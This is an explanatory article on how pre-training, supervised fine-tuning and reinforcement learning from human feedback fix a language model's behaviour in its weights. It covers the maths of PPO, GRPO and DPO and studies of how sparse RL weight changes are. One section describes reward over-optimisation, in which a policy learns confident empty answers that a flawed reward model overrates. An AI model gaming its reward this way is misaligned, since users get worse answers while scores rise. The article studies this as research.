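# How pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback fix a language model's behaviour in its weights

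## What does it mean to say that behaviour is baked into the weights?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training and ordinarily leaves unchanged while people use the model. For that reason, people often describe a chatbot's manner, knowledge and refusals as "baked in". The phrase can mean that the behaviour is stored in the weights, that it stays unchanged during use, or that it is hard to alter afterwards. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

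### Weights, tokens and the policy

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as consisting of its weights, also known as parameters, and the code that interprets them. Each weight sets how strongly activity in one unit of an artificial neural network influences activity in another. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says modern models have billions to trillions of parameters.

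The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its current input is called the context. The network uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time.

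OpenAI gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could plausibly continue with "right", "around" or "back". Suppose (the figures are invented) that the network gives "right" a probability of 0.70, "around" 0.15 and "back" 0.10, and splits the remaining 0.05 among all other options. Over many runs, about seven in ten completions will begin with "right". A model can therefore give different answers to the same question even though its weights have not changed.

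The rule that assigns these probabilities has a name borrowed from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning concerned with training by reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. His simplest case is a thermostat, where the state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy is to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. For a language model the state is the context and the action is the next token. If x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer y, and θ stands for all the weights together, then

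π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Papers on RL for language models often treat the whole answer as a single action, and this product is that action's probability. As long as the model's weights, θ, are fixed, a given context always yields the same probabilities. Changing θ can change them, and training searches for a θ whose probabilities the developer prefers.

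The weights start out random, so the model's guesses are more or less random too. As text passes through, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. On a page written partly to explain how it complies with privacy law, OpenAI stresses that the model keeps no copies of the sentences and that only the parameters change. This is best read as a description of the mechanism, meaning that the model has no file of sentences to look things up in. A sentence from the training text could still come out again, since the weights can make a familiar passage the most probable continuation of its own opening words.

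### The life of a model

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developer trains the network to predict the next token in text from the web, books, code and other documents. According to Lambert's slides, this text often amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, selected from ten to twenty times as much raw material. Predicting it well requires more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked solution, which a model can continue correctly only with some grasp of long multiplication. Similarly, continuing the record of a chess game requires knowledge of the rules of chess.

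Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering the user. OpenAI (2023) described how GPT-4's base model, given "write a story about a princess…", would usually extend the request, for instance with "…about a princess who loves horses", instead of writing the story. A base model can still serve as a rough assistant if the context makes a helpful answer the likely continuation. In 2021 work cited by Marks and colleagues, Askell and colleagues did this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

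Post-training, which covers all training after pre-training, makes the assistant's manner the default, so the model needs no preamble to adopt it. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example questions with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the material is much narrower.

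The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, though AI systems now supply many of these judgements. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to score answers in line with those choices. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure, in Lambert's words, "shifts parameters to make good tokens more likely". In a newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem, and training uses the result as the reward.

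The amount of data varies widely between recipes. By Lambert's rough figures, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for RLHF, used about 10,000 instruction examples and 100,000 preference comparisons. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million of each, plus about 10,000 prompts for RLVR.

Then the developer stops training and releases the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the "freeze" step is easy to miss. The developer releases improvements as new versions, each with its own weights and its own round of testing. Eventually the developer retires the old version, which does not change its weights. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according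 to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

### One prompt, two sets of weights

Lambert's book shows the effect of post-training by comparing two models' answers to the same prompt, the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The first model is Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has 405 billion weights and had been pre-trained by Meta but not post-trained. The Allen Institute made the second, Tülu 3 405B, by post-training the first.

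The base model continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", went on to John McCain, and then produced what looks like stray text from a web page about an executive order, a deadline for an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 answered "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

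Both texts begin with the same name, but at the next token the base model produced a comma and Tülu 3 produced "was". Each token then became part of the context for the next, and the texts diverged further. The fact about 2006 was evidently already available to the base model. In this instance, post-training changed the form of the answer and where it ended.

The comparison uses one hand-picked sample from each model. Post-trained models also normally receive questions wrapped in special tokens that mark the user's turn, so the two models may not have received exactly the same context. Tülu 3 went through SFT, preference tuning and RLVR, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these caused the difference. Lambert adds that newer base models are becoming more flexible because of changes to the data used late in pre-training, so the contrast would probably be less stark with one of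 those.

### Stored, unchanged during use, hard to alter

Trained behaviour is **stored in the weights** because training changes only the weights. Engineers write the surrounding code and choose the shape of the network, and the weights are all the model retains from the text, the example answers and the rewards. If Tülu 3 answers a question where its base model rambles, given the same context, the difference must come from the weights.

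The weights determine only part of a chatbot's behaviour. They hold a policy, which is a set of probabilities for every possible context, and the particular sentence produced depends on the context and a random draw. The company may also place standing instructions ahead of the user's first message and run separate programs that screen requests and answers, such as the classifiers OpenAI described in 2023. A refusal can therefore come from the weights, the instructions or the screening programs.

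Keeping the weights **unchanged during use** is a choice about deployment. It is mathematically possible to adjust them after every conversation, and a later section considers what would happen if a developer did, but there are practical reasons not to. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026, says that if every piece of user feedback updated the model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably cause it to lose much of its original training. Freezing the weights also means that people use the same version of the model that evaluators tested.

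The weights are frozen, but other things vary. The context differs between conversations and grows with every message. As the network processes the context, it computes intermediate values called activations, which depend on the input. If the weights are like the coefficients in a formula, the activations are like the figures worked out on the way to the answer. Random sampling adds further variation. Tools such as web search or code execution add text to the context, and that text affects the model's next tokens just as the user's text does.

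Stored notes are the easiest thing to mistake for a change in the weights. Transformer explains that when Claude appears to remember a user from last month, the product has kept information from earlier chats in a separate database, which the model can consult much as it would an attached file. OpenAI likewise gives ChatGPT users separate controls for memory and for whether their conversations may help train future models. Deleting a note removes it from the database but does not change the weights. The context alone can change behaviour a good deal, an effect researchers call in-context learning, but the change lasts only while the relevant text is in the context.

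A thumbs-up in a chat does not change the model at that moment. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity and may use it for research or to train its models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on the entire conversation when a user gives feedback, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Neither policy commits the company to training on the conversation. If it does, the conversation is one of a great many in the training data, and any effect appears in a later version of the model that everybody uses. Typed praise, such as "good, keep doing that", becomes part of the context and can influence the next reply, but it does not change the weights either.

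This is also consistent with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations, because the product improves from version to version while each version stays fixed. The Oxford initiative notes that developers disclose little about how often they update their models, so a user who notices a chatbot behaving differently may be unable to tell whether the cause is new weights, new standing instructions or random variation between responses.

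Whether trained behaviour is **hard to alter afterwards** is an empirical question that the other two senses don't settle. Even if Claude Opus 3's weights stay unchanged for decades, that wouldn't show how much a day of further training could change them. Developers often retrain released models. By 2023, OpenAI was letting customers submit examples of the behaviour they wanted and get back a version of the model with additional post-training, for their use alone.

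Removing one specific thing from the weights is difficult. A Claude user who withdraws permission for training stops future use of their data, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* states that the data remains part of models the company has already trained. According to the Oxford initiative, an operator can delete a bad document from a database, but nobody yet knows how to remove a bad pattern from the weights reliably. It adds that the weights behind a model's refusals are not separate from those behind its abilities, so training meant to improve the abilities can weaken the refusals. On this account, trained behaviour could be quite easy to disturb but very difficult to edit precisely.

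## How do pre-training and reward change the policy?

Pre-training and reinforcement learning change a policy by the same basic procedure. The developer defines a number that measures how well the model is doing. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change that number (the list of these effects is called the gradient), then moves every weight a little in the direction that improves the number. It repeats this step many thousands of times. In pre-training, the number depends on the probability the model gives to text that people wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward for text that the model produced.

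### Predicting the next token

Suppose the training text contains "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the example in Patel's *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). After "The quick brown fox", the model should give a high probability to "jumps", and one token later to "over". For a text of T tokens, training minimises the loss

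L(θ) = −log π_θ(tok₁) − log π_θ(tok₂ | tok₁) − … − log π_θ(tok_T | tok₁, …, tok_{T−1})

This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. The logarithms are for convenience, because the probabilities themselves can be awkwardly small. Patel calculates that a model with 32,000 equally likely tokens would give this nine-word sentence a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, while the sum of logarithms has nine terms of about −10.4 each.

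To see what the gradient of this loss does, take the unfinished sentence from the previous section, "Instead of turning left, she turned", with its invented probabilities of 0.70 for "right", 0.15 for "around" and 0.10 for "back". Suppose the training text continues with "around". The loss on that token is −log 0.15, or about 1.90. Write z_i for the network's score for token i. The probabilities are p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and differentiating the loss gives

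∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1 for the token that came next, and p_i for every other token

A step against this gradient raises the score of "around" in proportion to 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, and lowers the scores of "right" and "back" in proportion to 0.70 and 0.10. With a step size of 0.1, "around" goes from 0.15 to about 0.17 and "right" from 0.70 to about 0.68. (This treats the scores as if training could move them directly. In reality it moves the weights, which matters later.)

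Other documents continue the same words with "right", and training on them lowers the score of "around". If "around" follows this context in a fraction q of cases, the average push on its score is proportional to q − p, which is zero when p equals q. Pre-training therefore moves the policy towards the frequencies in the training text, whether or not the frequent continuation is true or useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, called this objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

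Supervised fine-tuning keeps this loss, with some practical differences that Lambert lists. Training usually leaves the user's prompt out of the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions, and the steps are typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pre-training. Imitation cannot express that one answer is better than another. Each example raises the probability of one text, and other answers become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one.

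### Turning comparisons into a reward

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and a comparison also carries information about what to avoid. To train on comparisons, developers need to convert them into a score. The usual method is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and assumes that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the scores:

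P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

If two answers score the same, each wins half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

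The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The gradient pushes the two scores apart, and the push is strongest where the reward model currently has them in the wrong order.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Reward models trained on these comparisons predicted the choices of the contractors in the training group 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so much of the models' error probably reflects real disagreement between people. A reward model's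 score is an estimate of what this one small group would prefer.

### Reward minus a charge for moving away

If training simply maximised this score, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. RLHF normally uses an objective with a second term:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of answers that the model generates. The second is the KL divergence from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, usually after SFT. For a single prompt,

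KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The KL divergence between the new policy and the reference model is zero when the two give the same probabilities, and grows quickly when the new policy often produces answers that the reference model would rarely produce. The developer sets β, which controls how heavily training penalises this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution. Lambert derives it in several steps, which come down to the following. Put both terms under one sum:

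J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the policy that maximizes this objective.

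Suppose a prompt has only three answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to 1.75. Dividing by that total gives the new probabilities, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Halving β would square each multiplier.

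| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Solution with β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Solution with β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |

With β = 1, C has the highest reward but is still the least likely answer, because its reference probability is so low. It overtakes A only when β falls below about 0.76. Putting all the probability on C would earn the full reward of 2, but at a KL of about 3.0, so at β = 1 the objective would be about −1.0, worse than the 0.35 for leaving the policy unchanged. Training thus multiplies the reference probabilities, which come from pre-training as modified by SFT, by a factor that depends on the reward.

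An answer with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, but a very small one has nearly the same effect. For example, with β = 1, a fourth answer with a reference probability of one in a billion and a very high reward of 10 would still appear only about once in 80,000 attempts.

### When the reward model is wrong

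The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the damage when the reward model scores an answer wrongly. We can add an answer D to the example. It is a string of confident but empty phrases, worth 0 to the user. The reference model produces D with probability 0.001, taken from A, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 5. With β = 1, D takes about 8% of the probability, and the average true reward still rises from 0.35 to 0.75. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, D takes 81%. The average score from the reward model then rises to 4.3, but the average true reward falls to 0.27, below its starting point.

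Researchers call this over-optimisation. The first careful measurement is now history and used models far smaller than today's. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve

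gold score = d (a − b log d)

fitted the reinforcement learning runs well, where a and b are constants for a given reward model. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Part of the explanation is ordinary noise. If a score is the true value plus a random error, picking high scores partly means picking errors that happened to raise the score. When the errors vary as much as the true values do, only half of the apparent gain is real. But Gao and colleagues point out that such noise would only slow the improvement and could not make the gold score fall. The fall suggests that the proxies were systematically wrong about the answers the optimised model had come to produce. That would be unsurprising, since a reward model learns from comparisons between typical answers and has little data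 on other kinds. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons were between answers from models that had been through SFT only.

There is good reason to limit how far the policy moves, but the evidence for using a KL penalty to do it is weaker. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given KL, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Lambert, however, states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. The 2022 data do not support him, though Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend heavily on the training settings.

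How far the policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL. If so, K should grow with log M, because a smaller K would waste some of the data and a larger one would risk over-optimisation. They tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-weight gold model, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the best gold scores closely. Returns diminish steeply, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The exact shape is less certain, because plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They also did no reinforcement learning, but picked the best of many sampled answers or reweighted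 the samples by the exponential formula above, so it is not yet known whether the rule holds when training changes the model's weights.

### One step of the policy gradient

The formula for π* gives the policy that training should produce. A developer can't apply it directly because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and there are too many to add up, even counting only short ones. So training has to work towards π* by sampling answers and adjusting the weights.

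Leave the KL term aside for a moment. The average reward for one prompt is Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y), and only π_θ depends on the weights. Its gradient is Σ_y r(y) ∇π_θ(y). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this becomes

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so the program can estimate it by generating a few answers, scoring them and averaging. This is the policy gradient. The estimate is noisy, and subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces the noise:

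∇J = E[(r(y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y)]

Subtracting the baseline b doesn't bias the gradient estimate, because the average of ∇log π_θ(y) is the gradient of Σ_y π_θ(y), which always equals 1 and so has gradient zero. The difference r − b, called the advantage, measures how much better an answer did than expected.

In the example with three answers, the baseline is the average reward of 0.35 and the step size is 0.1. The program samples C, whose advantage is 2 − 0.35 = 1.65. The gradient of log π(C) with respect to the scores z is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for C, −0.70 for A and −0.25 for B. The step multiplies these by 0.1 × 1.65 = 0.165, so C's score rises by 0.157 while A's falls by 0.116 and B's by 0.041. Converting the scores back to probabilities gives 0.676 for A, 0.260 for B and 0.063 for C, up from 0.050. B's probability also rises slightly, although its score fell, because A's score fell by more.

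The program draws C only once in twenty samples. It usually draws A, which has an advantage of −0.35, and the step then lowers A's probability from 0.700 to about 0.696. Averaged over many draws, the push on B's score is about twice the push on C's, even though C's reward is higher. If the model rarely produces a good answer, that answer's probability rises slowly at first, then faster as it becomes more common.

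To add the KL term, we replace the reward r(y) with an effective reward, r(y) − β log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)). At the first step the two policies are identical, so the logarithm is zero and the update is the same as the one above. That update makes C more likely than it is in the reference model, so with β = 1 its effective reward falls from 2 to about 1.76. At the optimal policy, all three answers have an effective reward of 0.56. None is better than average, so the expected update is zero.

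The gradient for a sampled answer has the same form as the gradient in next-token training, 1 − p for the token that appeared and −p for every other token. If the advantage were always 1, reward training would be the same as next-token training on the model's own answers. In practice, the advantage scales the step for each answer and reverses it when the answer did worse than expected.

### Shared weights

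So far, each answer has had its own score, which training could adjust separately. A language model computes the scores for every prompt from the same weights. If an update for answer y to prompt x moves the weights by η (r − b) ∇log π_θ(y | x), where η is the step size, then the log-probability of another answer y′ to another prompt x′ changes by roughly

η (r − b) × ∇log π_θ(y | x) · ∇log π_θ(y′ | x′)

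The dot stands for multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Rewarding one answer makes the other more likely if the two depend on the weights in similar ways, and less likely if they depend on them in opposite ways.

Developers rely on this effect. The InstructGPT training data was over 96% English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and that it could summarise and answer questions about computer code, which was also very rare in the data. The same training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English. To counter this, they added a third term to the objective, γ × E[log π_θ(text)], averaged over text from pre-training. This in effect continued pre-training alongside RLHF, and most of the decline in performance disappeared.

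The kind of training also affects how well a model handles a changed task. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues, who trained a model to navigate city streets using compass directions and then tested it with "left" and "right". The model chose the correct step in this test 80.8% of the time before training, 91.8% after reinforcement learning on the compass version, and 1.3% after SFT. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works on answers the model already produces, so each update stays close to the current policy, whereas SFT moves the policy towards outside text, even text the model was very unlikely to produce. This single comparison on one navigation task doesn't establish how general the difference is.

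### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Policy-gradient methods for language models mostly differ in how they estimate the advantage and how they keep steps from being too large.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the reward from each point in an answer, and uses its predictions as the baseline. PPO also limits how much a single batch of samples can change the policy. It divides an action's new probability by its probability when the program sampled it. Once this ratio passes 1 + ε for a well-rewarded action, further steps on that sample have no effect. In the example above, C's ratio after one step is 0.063/0.050, or about 1.27, so with ε = 0.2 that sample would not raise C's probability any further.

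Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does not use the additional network. The program samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the advantages are about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that prompt do not change the policy.

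Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids sampling altogether. Rearranging the formula for the ideal solution gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Only differences between rewards matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so when one substitutes this expression for the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the unmanageable Z cancels. What remains is a loss that the program can compute directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers:

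−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods, with very little tuning. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning has nonetheless turned out to work better, but admits that the advantage is hard to quantify. DPO is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from the 2022 experiments also fitted DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

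### From InstructGPT to the recipes of 2026

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT by adding only three stages to GPT-3's training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a reward model, and PPO on about 31,000 prompts. Their contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Later recipes have more stages, and a larger share of the reward comes from programs that check answers. DeepSeek's R1, published in 2025, is the best-documented example. According to Lambert, the company first fine-tuned its base model on more than 100,000 samples of worked reasoning, then ran RLVR until the results stopped improving. It used that model to generate answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on a set of about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. A last round of reinforcement learning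 combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

By late 2026, several developers were training specialist models separately and then merging them. The technical report for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first to describe the current form of this method. After a general round of SFT, Xiaomi trained separate copies of the model for different domains, with more SFT and a lot of reinforcement learning. A final model then generated its own answers and learned to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Moonshot AI used nine specialists for Kimi K3, while DeepSeek used more than ten for V4, as did NVIDIA for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The method is popular but not universal, and Lambert notes that recipes vary more than they used to. Some labs publish little about theirs.

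Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty, among them Mistral with its Magistral model. A program that checks a sum is much harder to exploit than a reward model, and runs have become longer, so developers want the policy to be free to change more. Setting β to zero removes the reference probabilities from the objective, and in principle the best policy is then whichever earns the most reward. The starting policy still matters in practice, because training can reinforce only the answers the policy samples. If the model never solves a problem, every attempt earns the same reward and the policy gradient is zero. So before training begins, many developers select problems that the model already solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

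## How much of the model does reinforcement learning change?

Researchers have measured how much reinforcement learning changes a model by comparing the weights before and after training, the probabilities that the old and new models give to the same answers, and the activity inside the network. A change that looks small on one of these measures can look large on another. Most of the evidence comes from RLVR on mathematics in fairly small open models, which outsiders can download and retrain. There is less evidence on RLHF, and much of it concerns DPO.

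### Comparing the weights before and after

The simplest test is to compare a model's weights before and after RL and count how many differ. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for ten models and seven training methods, counting DPO and similar preference methods as RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. When the Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 8B with DPO on preference pairs, 81% of the weights stayed the same as after SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RLVR directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, kept 86%. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in the models the researchers checked.

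The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the network, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The changes were also nearly full-rank. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and the rank of a change to the matrix is the number of independent directions in which the change alters the result. In four models, the average rank was over 99% of the maximum. But even a tiny change along a direction adds to the rank, so not all of those directions necessarily matter for behaviour.

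Next, the researchers noted which weights had changed, went back to the starting model and repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an RL method that they ran on mathematics problems. The second model scored as well as the first or slightly better, and 94.0% of its weights matched the first model's for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. For PRIME, roughly four fifths of the weights were certain to match, because they had not moved in the full run and were frozen in the repeat. The test scores are better evidence that training the frozen weights would have added little.

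### What rounding hides

These counts compare saved files, which can miss small changes to the weights. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so the next value above 0.02002 is 0.02014. If training adds 0.00003 to a weight stored as 0.02002, the result is 0.02005, which rounds back to 0.02002, and the saved file shows no change.

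The training program normally keeps a more precise copy of each weight in the 32-bit format float32, which preserves the change of 0.00003. A second change of the same size brings the total to 0.00006, just short of halfway between the two bfloat16 values. A third takes it past halfway, and the saved value rounds up to 0.02014.

Real steps are smaller than this. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used RLVR on mathematics to train five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. At their settings a step typically moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight near 0.02 needs about twenty steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. About 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same at each step, even though about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports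 even smaller steps for Qwen3-8B, mostly between 0.0000001 and 0.000001, while most of that model's weights are between 0.001 and 0.1 in size.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many weights changed during RL on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights. An average step changed about 99.5% of the float32 weights but only about 0.6% of their bfloat16 versions. In float16, which has finer spacing, the same kind of step changed 2.4% of the values, and in an 8-bit format it changed 0.07%. The paper reports the same pattern in bfloat16 for models of up to 671 billion weights. Over a whole run, the small changes add up, and more of the saved values differ than after a single step.

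Mukherjee and colleagues' method missed some changes because it treated two saved values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance makes no difference for a weight near 0.02, where neighbouring values that can be stored are further apart than that, but it hides real changes in very small weights. An appendix to their paper repeats the count with a tolerance a thousand times smaller, and some of the figures fall sharply.

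| Model | Training | Unchanged, original tolerance | Unchanged, strict tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO, preference pairs | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO, preference pairs | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO, answers marked good or bad | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO, mathematics | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO, mathematics | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, made a similar strict count on a newer set of models, nearly all of them trained by RLVR. RL left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% unchanged. The lowest RL figures came from a model with 1.5 billion weights and an unusually long training run on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. So the common claim that RL leaves over 70% of the weights unchanged is true of only some models.

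Two experiments also provide direct evidence that rounding produces the effect. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes every step larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their RL training in float32 and got a model that performed identically but had almost no unchanged weights.

RL moves nearly all the weights, most of them by very little, so it is misleading to say that it trains only a small part of the network. Many values in the saved bfloat16 files are still identical to those from the previous stage, which matters somewhat in practice because people run the model with those values. The difference between RL and SFT also remains under the stricter count.

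### Where the changes fall

RL and SFT may also differ in the kind of change they make. A weight matrix acts along a set of independent directions, more strongly along some than others. Zhu and colleagues compared the strongest directions before and after training. In one comparison, other researchers had trained two models from Qwen3-14B-Base to about the same level in mathematics, one by SFT and one by RL. RL barely changed the strongest directions or their strengths, whereas SFT changed both much more. Versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on preferences with DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model) showed the same pattern as the RLVR models.

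Zhu and colleagues think that the structure left by pre-training steers RL towards changes that disturb the network little. They compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and methods. In one middle layer, the weights that changed in both runs of a pair made up about 58% of those that changed in either, against about 43% expected by chance. When they rearranged two layers of another model without affecting its output and trained it again, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level.

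Rounding could also explain part of this overlap. Bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, so a step of a given size is more likely to show up in a small weight than in a large one. Runs that start from the same model have the same small weights, and rearranging a layer changes which ones are small. Zhu and colleagues reply that rounding cannot be the whole cause, because the training program adds up the changes in float32. However, Miahi and Belilovsky calculate from the sizes of the weights alone that 95% to 98% of single-step changes will be rounded away. Rounding is less of a problem for the comparison of strong directions, although RL might turn those directions less only because its changes are smaller overall.

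### How far the policy moves

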